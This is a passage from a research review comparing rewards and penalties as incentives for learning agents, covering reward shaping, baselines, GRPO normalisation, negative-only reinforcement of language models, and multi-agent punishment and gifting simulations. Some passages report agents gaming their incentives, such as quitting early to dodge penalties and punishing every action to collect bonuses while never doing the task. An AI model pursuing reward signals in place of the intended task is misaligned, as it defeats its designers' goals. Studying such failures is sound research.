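Suppose an agent can play up to ten rounds but can quit at any time, and its other payoffs cancel out. At the start of training, it cooperates half the time. With a penalty of 0.5 for each defection, it loses an average of 2.5 over ten rounds but loses nothing if it quits at once, so it may learn to quit before it learns to cooperate. With a bonus of 0.5 for each cooperative act, it gains an average of 2.5 by staying for all ten rounds. If there were no limit on rounds, the bonus would also give it a reason to drag out the task.

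A designer can correct for this by subtracting 0.5 from an agent's reward for every round left when it quits. The penalty and the bonus then differ by 5 units, however long the agent stays. This is an example of potential-based shaping, in which the designer assigns a value to each state of the environment and adds to each step's reward the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. Here the value of a state is 0.5 for each round left. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a proof by Ng and colleagues that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. In a group, this shaping preserves the set of equilibria but can change which one the agents reach.

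Language models can also learn to limit their penalties rather than succeed at the task, which is why Jha and colleagues didn't penalise failing teams. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), training gave a model a bonus for short correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty for long wrong ones. With the penalty, the model's reasoning collapsed into very short text and its accuracy fell. Removing the penalty prevented the collapse in one run but not in another, so the penalty was not the only cause.

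#### Learning without a baseline

Most training methods subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the agent expected, from the reward it received. Without a baseline, a reward of zero produces no learning. For example, consider an agent trained without one that cooperates 1% of the time and whose only reward is either a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating or a penalty of 0.5 for defecting. With the bonus, it learns only from the 1% of actions that are cooperative, by a large amount each time, while with the penalty it learns from the other 99%, by a small amount each time. The average change is the same, but after 50 actions about 60% of agents trained with the bonus have never received it and so haven't changed.

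When cooperation is rare, rewarding it costs the designer little, but the agent also learns very little because it seldom receives the bonus. When cooperation is common, the bonus gives frequent feedback and the penalty hardly any. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline removes this difference, because a cooperative act then counts as +0.495 and a defection as −0.005 under either incentive.

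#### Starting estimates

Some agents estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose nobody else contributes, so that keeping the stake yields 1.0 and contributing yields 0.6. Both estimates start at 0.8, and the agent happens to keep its stake first. With a bonus of 0.5 for contributing, the agent still receives 1.0 for keeping its stake. This is above its estimate, so it continues to keep its stake and never discovers that contributing would yield 1.1. With a penalty of 0.5 for keeping the stake, it receives only 0.5. Its estimate for keeping falls, so it tries contributing, and it eventually settles on contributing because 0.6 is more than 0.5. A constant shift in the rewards therefore changes how much the agent explores. An agent that also tries actions at random would find the better action in both cases, though more slowly with the bonus.

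Penalties for failed attempts to coordinate can discourage exploration. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which two agents share every reward and each has three actions. They earn 10 if both choose the first action and 4 if both choose the third, but lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second. While the partner still acts at random, the first action earns −3.33 on average and the third earns 1.33. Agents that learn from these averages end up choosing the third action and earning 4 instead of 10, although they have no conflict of interest. Designers can reduce the problem by starting agents with high reward estimates, by making them learn faster from good results than from bad ones, or by having them ignore some of the worst results.

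#### Detection errors

A designer also has to tell cooperation from defection. Suppose a detector flags 90% of defections but also 20% of cooperative acts. A penalty of *b* on every flagged act then lowers a defector's reward by 0.9*b* on average and a cooperator's by 0.2*b*, a difference of 0.7*b*. The penalty therefore has to exceed 0.57, instead of 0.4 with perfect detection. A bonus of *b* for every unflagged act produces the same difference, so detection errors alone don't favour either incentive.

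Rewards and penalties have different effects when some acts go unrecognised as either cooperation or defection. If the detector recognises every contribution but an agent can hide its defection, a penalty of 0.5 leaves the hidden defector with its full advantage of 0.4 over a contributor. A bonus of 0.5 puts the contributor 0.1 ahead. The penalty works better if contributions are hard to see and defections are obvious.

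Basing rewards on the final result can also penalise good behaviour. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines language models that search for information in several steps. When the final answer was wrong, training penalised every step, including many that were probably right. Similarly, a penalty for a team's failure could punish its most helpful members.

### Normalising rewards within a batch

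Many methods for training language models compare several attempts at the same task. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any amount added equally to every attempt's reward.

Suppose a batch contains one cooperative attempt and three defections, and the incentive of 0.5 is the only reward:

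| Incentive | Rewards | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 |
| Penalty | 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.375 | 0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 |

The model learns exactly the same from the reward and the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the incentive's size, so a bonus of 5 would have no more effect here than one of 0.5. In the public goods game, if nothing else varies within the batch, a bonus of 0.41 works as well as a much larger one because it is just enough to turn the difference of −0.4 positive.

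If all four attempts are defections, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, however large the penalty. Agents that never try cooperating can't learn to cooperate this way. If the rewards vary in size, training can reinforce an attempt just because the others were worse. With penalties of 1, 3 and 5, the average reward is −3, so training makes the attempt with the penalty of 1 more likely.

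Normalisation therefore restores the equivalence in a one-step choice with a fixed set of attempts, but it can't do so if the incentive changes how long an episode lasts or which situations the agent enters.

### Learning only from right or only from wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens when a language model learns from only one kind of feedback. They trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each batch. One version was trained only to make right answers more likely, and another only to make wrong answers less likely. They had to switch off normalisation for both versions because the remaining rewards were all the same, and normalising would have turned them to zero.

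They measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of up to 256 attempts was right. These are the results for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of test problems, in percent:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
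| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from wrong answers improved the model almost as much as ordinary training and kept its answers varied. Learning only from right answers raised the success rate on a single attempt but made the model worse than the untrained one over many attempts. The differences on AIME are less certain than they look because it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

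The result is surprising because the two kinds of training have the same goal in theory. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 100%, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. They differ in practice because training uses only eight attempts out of an enormous number of possible answers. Suppose the model gives two different right answers 30% and 10% of the time, and two different wrong answers 50% and 10% of the time. If training penalises the more common wrong answer, the other three answers become more likely in proportion to their current probabilities, so the more common right answer gains most. If training instead rewards the more common right answer, all the others become less likely, including the second right answer.

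A penalty works well if the model's next most likely answers are good ones. For example, an agent in a group might be able to share, hoard or do nothing. Penalising hoarding helps if the agent was already inclined to share, but if it did nothing more often than it shared, most of the probability taken from hoarding goes to doing nothing.

#### How far the result extends

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three models. One model improved with either kind of feedback, but improved more with both. Another reasoned worse after receiving either kind alone. The third learned to guess without reasoning when it learned only from right answers, and eventually produced garbled text when it learned only from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that only certain models benefit from learning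 only from wrong answers. When they varied the weights, the ratio between positive and negative feedback mattered more than the size of either, and giving negative feedback twice the weight of positive feedback worked best.

Other evidence suggests that negative feedback needs some positive feedback alongside it. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of learning only from wrong answers, but not when right answers also had a small weight. In the search-agent runs where the model's language broke down, negative signals outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. The kind of wrong answer matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors.

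These results are at most suggestive for groups of agents. A wrong answer in mathematics earns nothing, whereas defection earns more than cooperation until the incentive makes up the difference. The right answer also stays the same while the model learns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that the usual guarantees that learning will settle on the best policy no longer apply when other agents are learning too. Varied behaviour may not be an advantage either. One right answer in 256 attempts is useful if somebody can check them all, but a partner who cooperates unpredictably is hard to work with. But agents that keep trying different actions are more likely to discover cooperation.

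### Whether cooperation lasts

In the evolutionary models, punishment sustains cooperation if the population returns to cooperating after a shock. If the designer freezes an agent's policy, the agent can keep cooperating after the incentive ends. An agent that is still learning can detect that the incentive is gone, and how soon it does may depend on whether the incentive was a reward or a penalty.

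Suppose an agent estimates the value of each action and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. If keeping the stake without any incentive has a value of 0, contributing without one has a value of −0.4. A bonus of 0.5 raises the value of contributing to 0.1. If the designer withdraws the bonus, the agent's estimate for contributing starts to fall immediately, because the agent contributes in every round. After three rounds the estimate is below 0, and the agent starts to defect.

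With a penalty of 0.5, the agent has learned that defecting is worth −0.5 and therefore contributes. If the designer withdraws the penalty, nothing changes for the agent until it defects. If it tries defecting once in a hundred rounds, it needs three tries, or about 300 rounds, to raise its estimate above −0.4 and switch. An agent that never explores would go on contributing indefinitely. The effect of a penalty therefore outlasts that of a reward, whereas Lefebvre and Stenger found the opposite among people. The difference between penalty and reward disappears with batch normalisation, because the agent then learns only from batches that contain both actions, whichever incentive the designer has withdrawn.

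Geng and colleagues calculate how exploration affects forgetting. They express a preference as log-odds, which are 0 when two actions are equally likely and positive when the agent favours the first. If *z* is the log-odds of cooperating, *D* is the current advantage of cooperating and η is the strength of exploration, then

d*z*/d*t* = *D* − η*z*

Exploration steadily erodes a preference, so the agent has to keep experiencing an advantage to maintain it. The effect of past advantages fades over a time of about 1/η. Suppose a penalty of 0.6 gives contributing an advantage of 0.2, and η is 0.1. The log-odds of contributing settle at 2, so the agent contributes 88% of the time. If the penalty is then removed, the advantage becomes −0.4, and the agent contributes half the time after 4 units of time and 14% of the time after 10. Without exploration, the preference keeps growing as long as the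 penalty lasts. An agent that started undecided and trained with the penalty for 100 units would need 50 units without it to return to contributing half the time.

Exploration therefore helps agents escape from defection if cooperation earns more reward, but it also makes them unlearn cooperation sooner if it no longer does. This calculation assumes that the critic always has the correct values of both actions. An agent that has to try defecting to learn its value would unlearn cooperation more slowly.

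Language model training often includes a term that keeps the model close to a reference version, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Geng and colleagues note that this term also makes learned preferences decay, but towards the reference model's behaviour instead of random choice. A model whose reference version already tends to cooperate may therefore lose less cooperation when an incentive ends.

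When a penalty remains in force but nobody triggers it, its effect depends on who applies it. If the designer does, an agent that tries defecting is still worse off and learns to cooperate again. If peers do, their willingness to punish can fade, much as it does through drift in the evolutionary models. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) points out that two strategies earn the same if they differ only in situations that never occur, so learning can't favour one over the other. If an agent uses a neural network, updates for other situations can change how it would respond to a defector, and a group can lose its punishers without any change in its payoffs.

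## Simulations in which learning agents punish one another

When a designer penalises defection, the agents only have to learn to stop defecting, but agents that must punish each other also have to learn to punish. Learning each behaviour depends on the other. An agent has little reason to cooperate until others punish defectors fairly reliably, and little reason to punish as long as punishing only reduces its own reward.

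### Why agents don't learn costly punishment

An agent that gives up 2 units to fine a defector loses them immediately. If the fine teaches the defector to cooperate, the punisher gains only many rounds later, as does everyone who left the punishing to someone else. The punisher may never learn to connect this gain with the fine, because standard methods credit an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, while the defector may need many episodes to change its policy. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, note that ordinary reinforcement learners don't reason about how their behaviour will affect other agents.

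Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, calculated how strongly learning works against punishers in a one-round public goods game. Their agents learn by policy gradient and can contribute, contribute and punish, defect, or stay out of the game. The push towards punishing, minus the push towards merely contributing, is

−*k* × (the sum of the other agents' probabilities of defecting)

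where *k* is the cost of punishing one defector. In their example, there are ten agents and *k* is 0.35. If each of the other nine defects 20% of the time, a punisher earns 0.63 less than a plain contributor. The difference is zero only when nobody defects. This is the second-order free riding of the evolutionary models, and it led to the same result: from every starting point, the group ended up without cooperation.

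The size of the fine doesn't appear in the formula. A heavier fine deters defectors more, but it doesn't reduce the punisher's disadvantage. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) draws the same distinction in an evolutionary model, where the cost of punishing determines how far punishers fall behind and the size of the fine directly affects welfare.

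Dong and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, punishers also fined contributors who didn't punish. Cooperation then became stable once punishers were common enough, which happened in one of the three runs they show. In the second, they pushed agents that behaved alike in the game to punish alike too. They did this by sometimes converting the smaller of two groups, punishers and non-punishing contributors, to the behaviour of the larger. This made cooperation stable from a wider range of starting points than the first remedy did, but it supports punishment only where punishers already outnumber non-punishing contributors. The designer also imposes this push, so it doesn't arise from anything the agents gain by punishing.

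Forcing agents to punish defectors can reduce cooperation. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 learning agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperators had to punish their defecting neighbours 20% of the time. Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When each punishment cost the punisher 0.4, a fine of 0.62 reduced cooperation to almost nothing, while a fine of 0.63 led to a high level of cooperation. Only cooperators had to punish, so agents could avoid the cost by defecting. Near the tipping point, the same settings could lead to either outcome, depending on the population's starting state and chance.

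### Testing punishment with and without a bounty

Agents might still learn to give up reward to punish others if punishing improved their reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* with five agents that learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. In each of 20 runs per experiment, the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

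After each round, the two players in a pair could punish each other (direct punishment), or two agents from outside the pair each judged one of the players and could punish that player (third-party punishment). A further set of experiments allowed both.

Each of these arrangements had two versions. In one, the experimenters paired agents at random. In the other, every agent chose a partner at the start of each episode after seeing everyone's reputation score. The chosen partner couldn't refuse, so popular agents played more rounds. An agent's reputation score rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator.

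An agent that punished another lost 10 units and its target lost only 3, a much worse rate than in most experiments with people. However, an agent that punished a defector got 7 or 12 units back, depending on the experiment.

| Punishment | Effect on the punisher | Effect on the target | Total effect on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a defector, with 7 units back | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Of a defector, with 12 units back | +2 | −3 | −1 |
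| Of a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

When agents lost a net 3 units by punishing a defector, they didn't learn to punish, and all agents in every population ended up defecting, even when they could choose partners by reputation. When agents gained a net 2 units by punishing a defector, all six arrangements led to cooperation.

Peer punishment therefore worked only because the designer had set up the environment to reward agents for punishing defectors. That reward required identifying who had defected, and a designer with that information could penalise defectors directly or, with much the same effect on a simple learner, reward cooperators.

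The target loses only 3 units, so most of the 12-unit bounty must come from outside the pair. If the group had to pay for the bounty, punishing a defector would cost the group 13 units in total instead of 1.

#### Why reputation didn't cover the cost

In Hilbe and Traulsen's evolutionary model, a reputation for punishing defectors makes punishment profitable because partners cooperate to avoid a fine. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents had less opportunity to respond this way. With direct punishment, they saw only their own and their partner's previous moves when deciding whether to cooperate. With third-party punishment, they also saw reputation scores, but these combined cooperation and punishment. A score of 10 could mean ten cooperative acts or five punished defectors, so an agent couldn't tell from the score whether its partner was likely to punish.

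A punisher could also benefit by attracting more partners, but only from the next episode on, and extra partners help little if they all defect. The experiment therefore shows that this particular reputation system couldn't make up for a loss of 3 units. It doesn't rule out that a separate, visible record of who punishes defectors could.

In further experiments, Dasgupta and Musolesi varied what the scores recorded and who could see them. Scores based only on punishment produced the most cooperation in the first 500 episodes, but later produced much less than scores that also included cooperation and defection. Showing the scores to agents deciding whether to punish led to widespread defection under both direct and third-party punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that punishment works better when agents respond to what the target has just done than to its whole history.

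#### Punishing cooperators first

Untrained agents act mostly at random, so at first they punish cooperators as well as defectors. If an agent is fined as often for cooperating as for defecting, the fines don't offset the higher reward it gets from the game for defecting.

With direct punishment, this phase lasted for well over a hundred episodes. Agents often punished cooperators, and the group's total reward fell. From about episode 140, agents began to punish defectors more, because defectors were plentiful and punishing one earned a bounty. By about episode 265, those who punished almost always chose defectors. Punishment could then teach agents to cooperate, but cooperation took off only around episode 350. After that, punishment became rare because few defectors were left.

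With third-party punishment, agents were better early in training at punishing defectors rather than cooperators, and cooperation spread sooner. But they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before all the agents had seen enough examples to learn whom to punish.

#### The most cooperation and the least welfare

The arrangement with the most cooperation had the lowest total reward:

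| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | Highest | Almost none |
| Two outsiders | Higher | Lower | Some |
| The partner and two outsiders | Highest | Lowest | Some, with twice as many opportunities |

Groups that combined both kinds of punishment also learned to cooperate fastest. But each misdirected punishment lowered the group's total payoff by 13 units, and these groups had twice as many chances to make that mistake. Groups with direct punishment and partner choice earned the most, even though roughly a tenth of their agents still defected. Choosing the arrangement with the highest rate of cooperation would therefore have left the agents worst off.

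These totals include the bounties. With direct punishment, nearly every punishment at the end of training earned a bounty, while with the other two arrangements some earned nothing. The ranking might therefore change if the bounties came out of the group's own earnings.

Under direct punishment, choosing partners raised cooperation a little and removed small cycles in which free riding increased, punishment followed and free riding declined again. Under third-party punishment, it slightly delayed cooperation, perhaps because the agents had more to learn. Dasgupta and Musolesi found much the same overall pattern in populations of 5 to 30 agents.

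### Earlier ways of paying the punisher

Researchers had already tried rewarding agents for punishing others, by taking the reward from the punished agent, having the environment supply it, or adding an internal bonus to the punisher's own reward.

#### Fines that go to the punisher

In the simulations by Schmid and colleagues, each agent chooses whether to cooperate and, at the same time, whether to penalise its partner for cooperating, for defecting or not at all. If the partner does what the agent chose to penalise, the agent takes a fine from the partner's reward and keeps it, so the fine leaves the group's total reward unchanged. If not, there is no fine, and the agent loses nothing by having guessed wrong.

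In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 1 and a lone defector earned 1.5. Without fines, some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection. With a fine of 2, the agents consistently learned to cooperate after about 500 of the 4,000 rounds. In a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents, more than 90% learned to cooperate.

This solves the problem of costly punishment, but the rule also rewards agents for penalising cooperators. Of 64 agents, about 50 ended up cooperating and penalising defectors, about 10 cooperated but penalised other cooperators, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperators.

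It is puzzling that so many agents kept penalising defectors, because an agent that switched to penalising cooperators would collect far more fines. When about 60 of the 64 agents cooperate, a randomly chosen partner is a cooperator more than nine times in ten. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium when they analysed the two-player version, and suggest that the agents settled on cooperation because they explored less as training went on. Cooperation may therefore have lasted only because the agents stopped trying alternatives, and agents that kept learning after deployment might discover that they earn more by punishing cooperators.

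#### A pointless rule that improves aim

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, simulated agents that could gain from only one kind of punishment. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries. One of the 24 types of berry was poisonous, and the poison took effect 100 steps later, cutting the value of every further berry from 4 points to 1. In some experiments, eating this berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could then punish it.

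An agent lost 20 points for firing a punishing beam, and the target lost 35. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Each punishment therefore lowered the group's total by 20 points if the target had broken the taboo and by 55 if it had not.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without the taboo. When the taboo was in place, they first stopped punishing innocent agents, then got better at punishing rule-breakers, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. Dasgupta and Musolesi, who modelled their bounty on this work, saw their own agents learn in the same order.

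Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry, which gave the agents more practice at punishing rule-breakers. These agents learned faster to avoid the forbidden berries, and eventually ate fewer of them in total than agents with one taboo, even though twice as many types were forbidden. They were also less likely to relapse into punishing innocent agents. However, the group's total reward was higher only in the middle of training, and punishing agents for eating harmless berries was wasteful.

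The result fits the suggestion that Dasgupta and Musolesi's third-party punishers saw too few defectors to learn to target them. But it provides little evidence about social dilemmas. The poison harmed only the agent that ate it, and berries were plentiful, so no agent gained at the others' expense by eating the wrong one. The environment also marked the rule-breakers, so agents did not have to work out what to punish.

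#### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to learn for themselves which behaviour to punish. Every agent could see a public record of who had punished whom, in what situation, and when someone could have punished but didn't. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then received an internal bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and an internal penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when it didn't.

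In one game, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. The berries grew faster when most of them were the same colour. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. The agents had to agree on a colour, and each had a reason to eat while others did the planting. In the other game, they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and then share the work.

In both games, agents with the classifier agreed more often on what to do and earned more in total than agents without it. The totals include losses from being punished but not the internal bonuses and penalties. Agents with the classifier punished as much as the others in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from better-aimed punishment.

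The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early, even a bad one. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the gains appeared early and then faded, so Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers partway through. They suggest that the gains may have faded because agents still punished at random after most had begun to cooperate, which taught the classifiers that the group disapproved of cooperation. Alternatively, the classifiers may have forgotten how to recognise free riding once it became rare.

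When each agent could learn only from the punishments it saw firsthand, the group did better than without classifiers but worse than with the public record. The record described acts rather than individuals, so the agents learned a shared standard from it without anyone gaining a lasting reputation.

#### When the payment becomes the goal

An agent may pursue the reward for punishing instead of the task. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation* compares several methods in the Coin Game, which has two agents. Each agent earns 1 point for every coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Tang and colleagues report that under one method, which rewards agents for punishing in line with the group, both agents punished every action and earned the rewards for doing so, but never learned to collect coins.

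In three other games, a method based on the one by Schmid and colleagues did worse than ordinary learners that could punish but received no bonus for it. The researchers who made these comparisons were proposing a rival method, and different settings might have helped the older methods. Even so, an agent that earns a bonus for punishing benefits when others do something it can punish.

### Punishing by formula

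Tang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that agents benefit from punishing others. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, agents give up some of their reward to punish others and receive nothing in return.

The first part detects defection. Each agent trains a separate network to predict which action by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network gives every possible action a probability, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions, and an extra term keeps it from putting all the probability on one action. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which means above 50% when there are two actions. The agent stops updating this network before it learns how to play. Defection therefore means whatever hurts the observer, which in a social dilemma is usually the same as failing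 to cooperate.

The second part scales the fine so that the most harmful action gets the full amount and other defections get less, in proportion to their probabilities. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, agents who contributed nothing received the full fine, those who contributed 0.1 of their stake received 79% of it, and those who contributed 0.2 received 70%. Full contributors received no fine.

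The third part reduces punishment that isn't working. An agent starts out punishing every defection. It divides the past into periods and counts a period as a failure if the other agent's defection didn't fall noticeably, unless it was already close to zero. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of failed periods, so an agent whose punishment failed in three of five periods punishes 40% of the time.

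These formulas determine when and how much each agent punishes, and the agent learns only how to play the game. This rules out second-order free riding, in which an agent avoids the losses from punishing by leaving it to others. The method therefore doesn't show that self-interested agents would learn to punish. Tang and colleagues also tested agents with a second network that learned when to punish, and trained it to increase the whole group's reward instead of the agent's own. Even these agents failed to learn an effective way to punish.

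*LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) studies public goods games on a grid in which an external rule fines each defector in proportion to the number of cooperators next to it. Those cooperators pay nothing, and the fine is effectively a training penalty.

#### How large the fine has to be

In the public goods game with five players, a stake of 1 and a multiplier of 3, contributing pays once each of the other four players fines a free rider more than 0.1. Tang and colleagues derive this threshold from a general formula. With *n* players, a stake of *e*, a multiplier of *r* and a fine of δ from each of the other players, the advantage of contributing is

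*er*/*n* − *e* + (*n* − 1)δ,

which is 4δ − 0.4 in the five-player game. They also include an amount *b* that every player expects to spend on punishing, but it cancels out because it is the same whether or not the player contributes.

They then trained agents with fines and punishment costs from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.1:

| Fine (δ) | Cost of punishing | Does contributing pay, according to the formula? | Full cooperation in the simulation? |
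|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 1.4 | No, the two choices pay the same | No |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.4 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 or more | 0 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

Tang and colleagues describe the results as highly consistent with the theory. The two are close when the cost of punishing is low, since the measured threshold is then between 0.1 and 0.2. But at a fine of 0.2, whether the agents fully cooperated depended on the cost of punishing, which should have no effect according to the formula.

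One possible reason is that a high cost makes it harder to learn from experience. Suppose punishing costs 1.4 and each of the other four players defects half the time. An agent that punishes every defection then spends an average of 2.8 per round, with a standard deviation of 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, contributing is better by only 0.4, which is easy to miss when payoffs vary this much.

#### Assumptions in the proof

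The proof assumes that all the other players punish every defection. If each punishes with probability *q*, a free rider loses 4*q*δ on average, and the threshold for the fine rises to 0.1/*q*, which is 0.2 at *q* = 0.5. The method itself lowers *q* when defection doesn't decline. If agents learn slowly, perhaps because of the high cost of punishing, their peers may punish less, which makes defection more profitable. A fine well above 0.1 keeps defection unprofitable even if *q* falls somewhat.

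The proof also assumes that an agent spends the same amount on punishing, *b*, whether or not it contributes. This is reasonable for a single round of Tang and colleagues' game, where free riders automatically fine other free riders. It would be wrong if only contributors punished, as in Zhao and colleagues' simulation. Suppose two of the other four players contribute and two don't. A free rider then pays two fines, while a contributor pays to punish two defectors. If punishing costs *c*, contributing is better only when

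2δ − 0.4 − 2*c* > 0,

which means that δ must exceed *c* + 0.2. In most of their experiments, Tang and colleagues set the fine equal to the cost of punishing, and this condition could then never hold. Cooperation at such prices depends on free riders helping to enforce a rule that they themselves break.

#### What the reported returns leave out

Tang and colleagues compared their method with seven others in four simulated games, with five training runs each. The games were the Coin Game, clearing snow, hunting together, and gathering berries without damaging the supply. Their method earned the highest return in all four.

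These returns count only what agents earned from the game itself, so they do not measure welfare. They leave out the fines and the cost of punishing, which the agents did lose during training. The omission probably matters little at the end of training, when agents rarely defect and so rarely punish, but it could matter a lot earlier. In the public goods game, the standard fine and the cost of punishing were both 0.7. If all five agents defect and each punishes the other four at full strength, there are 20 punishments and the group loses 28 units in one round. Full cooperation earns the group only 10 units a round more than full defection, so making up that loss takes almost three rounds of cooperation.

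The same omission affects the test of the method's adaptive part, which reduces punishment after it fails. When the agents always punished defection instead, their returns hardly changed. In the snow game, for example, they were 119.5 rather than 119.6. A measure that ignores what agents lose by punishing can't show the benefit of punishing less. That benefit is probably small anyway among agents that learn to cooperate. But against an agent programmed always to defect, the adaptive version punished less and less, while the version without this part kept punishing in vain.

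Detection mattered much more. When an untrained network replaced the defection detector, the agents still punished, but for the wrong actions, and the return fell from 119.6 to 31.8 in the snow game and from 24.6 to almost nothing in the Coin Game.

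## Simulations that reward cooperation, and direct comparisons with penalties

Like an agent that punishes, an agent that rewards another loses something at once and gains only if the other agent later changes its behaviour. The two can affect the group very differently, however, because a fine usually destroys part of the group's payoff, while a reward that one agent pays out of its own earnings only transfers payoff to another agent.

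### Gifts

Lupu and Precup introduced gifting to reinforcement learning in 2020. Agents get extra actions that give part of their own reward to others, and they choose whether to use them. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied a version in which the recipients gain exactly what the giver loses, so any rise in the total reward has to come from better play. In Rand and colleagues' experiment with people, by contrast, each reward was worth three times what the giver paid, which explained much of the extra earnings.

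Wang and colleagues proved that in a game played once, an agent earns more by keeping its gift, whatever the others do. Gifting therefore adds no new equilibrium in which agents always choose the same action. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defection is still the best choice for both players. Gifting might, however, help agents reach a good equilibrium that already exists but that they often miss.

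Their main example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or to forage. If both hunt, each earns 2. A forager earns 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. The obstacle to cooperation is the risk of hunting alone. With a loss of 6, hunting earns more than foraging on average only if the partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time. The game isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense, because nobody gains by foraging when the partner hunts.

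Wang and colleagues trained agents by deep Q-learning from 1,024 random starting points, with and without the option to give away 10 units. The last two columns show how often all the agents ended up hunting.

| Game | How often the partner must hunt for hunting to pay | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Loss of 6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Loss of 10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
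| Loss of 6, four players | – | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Loss of 6, ten rounds | – | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest and were slightly harmful where it was safest. Even in the best case, nearly four fifths of the pairs failed to hunt together. The gifts were also very large, at five times what a successful hunter earns.

#### Why gifts helped

Wang and colleagues explain that gifts make hunting less risky. This can't be the whole explanation for the one-round game, because the players choose their gifts and their actions at the same time. The recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift raises both payoffs equally.

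Wang and colleagues also calculated how two agents would learn if they followed the exact policy gradient. Gifts enlarged the set of starting points that led to hunting, and larger gifts enlarged it more. In this calculation, the benefit must come from the giver's loss. An agent that gives away 10 units loses that much reward, so training shifts it towards the two actions without a gift and strengthens whichever of them it already prefers.

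Suppose both agents hunt without giving 40% of the time and choose each of the other three actions (foraging without giving, hunting and giving, and foraging and giving) 20% of the time. With a loss of 6, hunting earns −1.2 on average and foraging earns 1, before gifts. This difference lowers the agent's preference for hunting over foraging by 0.62 per unit of learning, but the loss from giving raises it by 0.80, so the agent at first moves towards hunting even though hunting earns less. If it had started with a preference for foraging, the loss from giving would have pushed it towards foraging.

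The easier path to cooperation in the one-round game is therefore not evidence that agents learned to reward hunters. They could have learned to do so in the repeated game, where each agent sees its partner's last move. Wang and colleagues warn that repetition may also create new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift.

### Rewards that anticipate the recipient's learning

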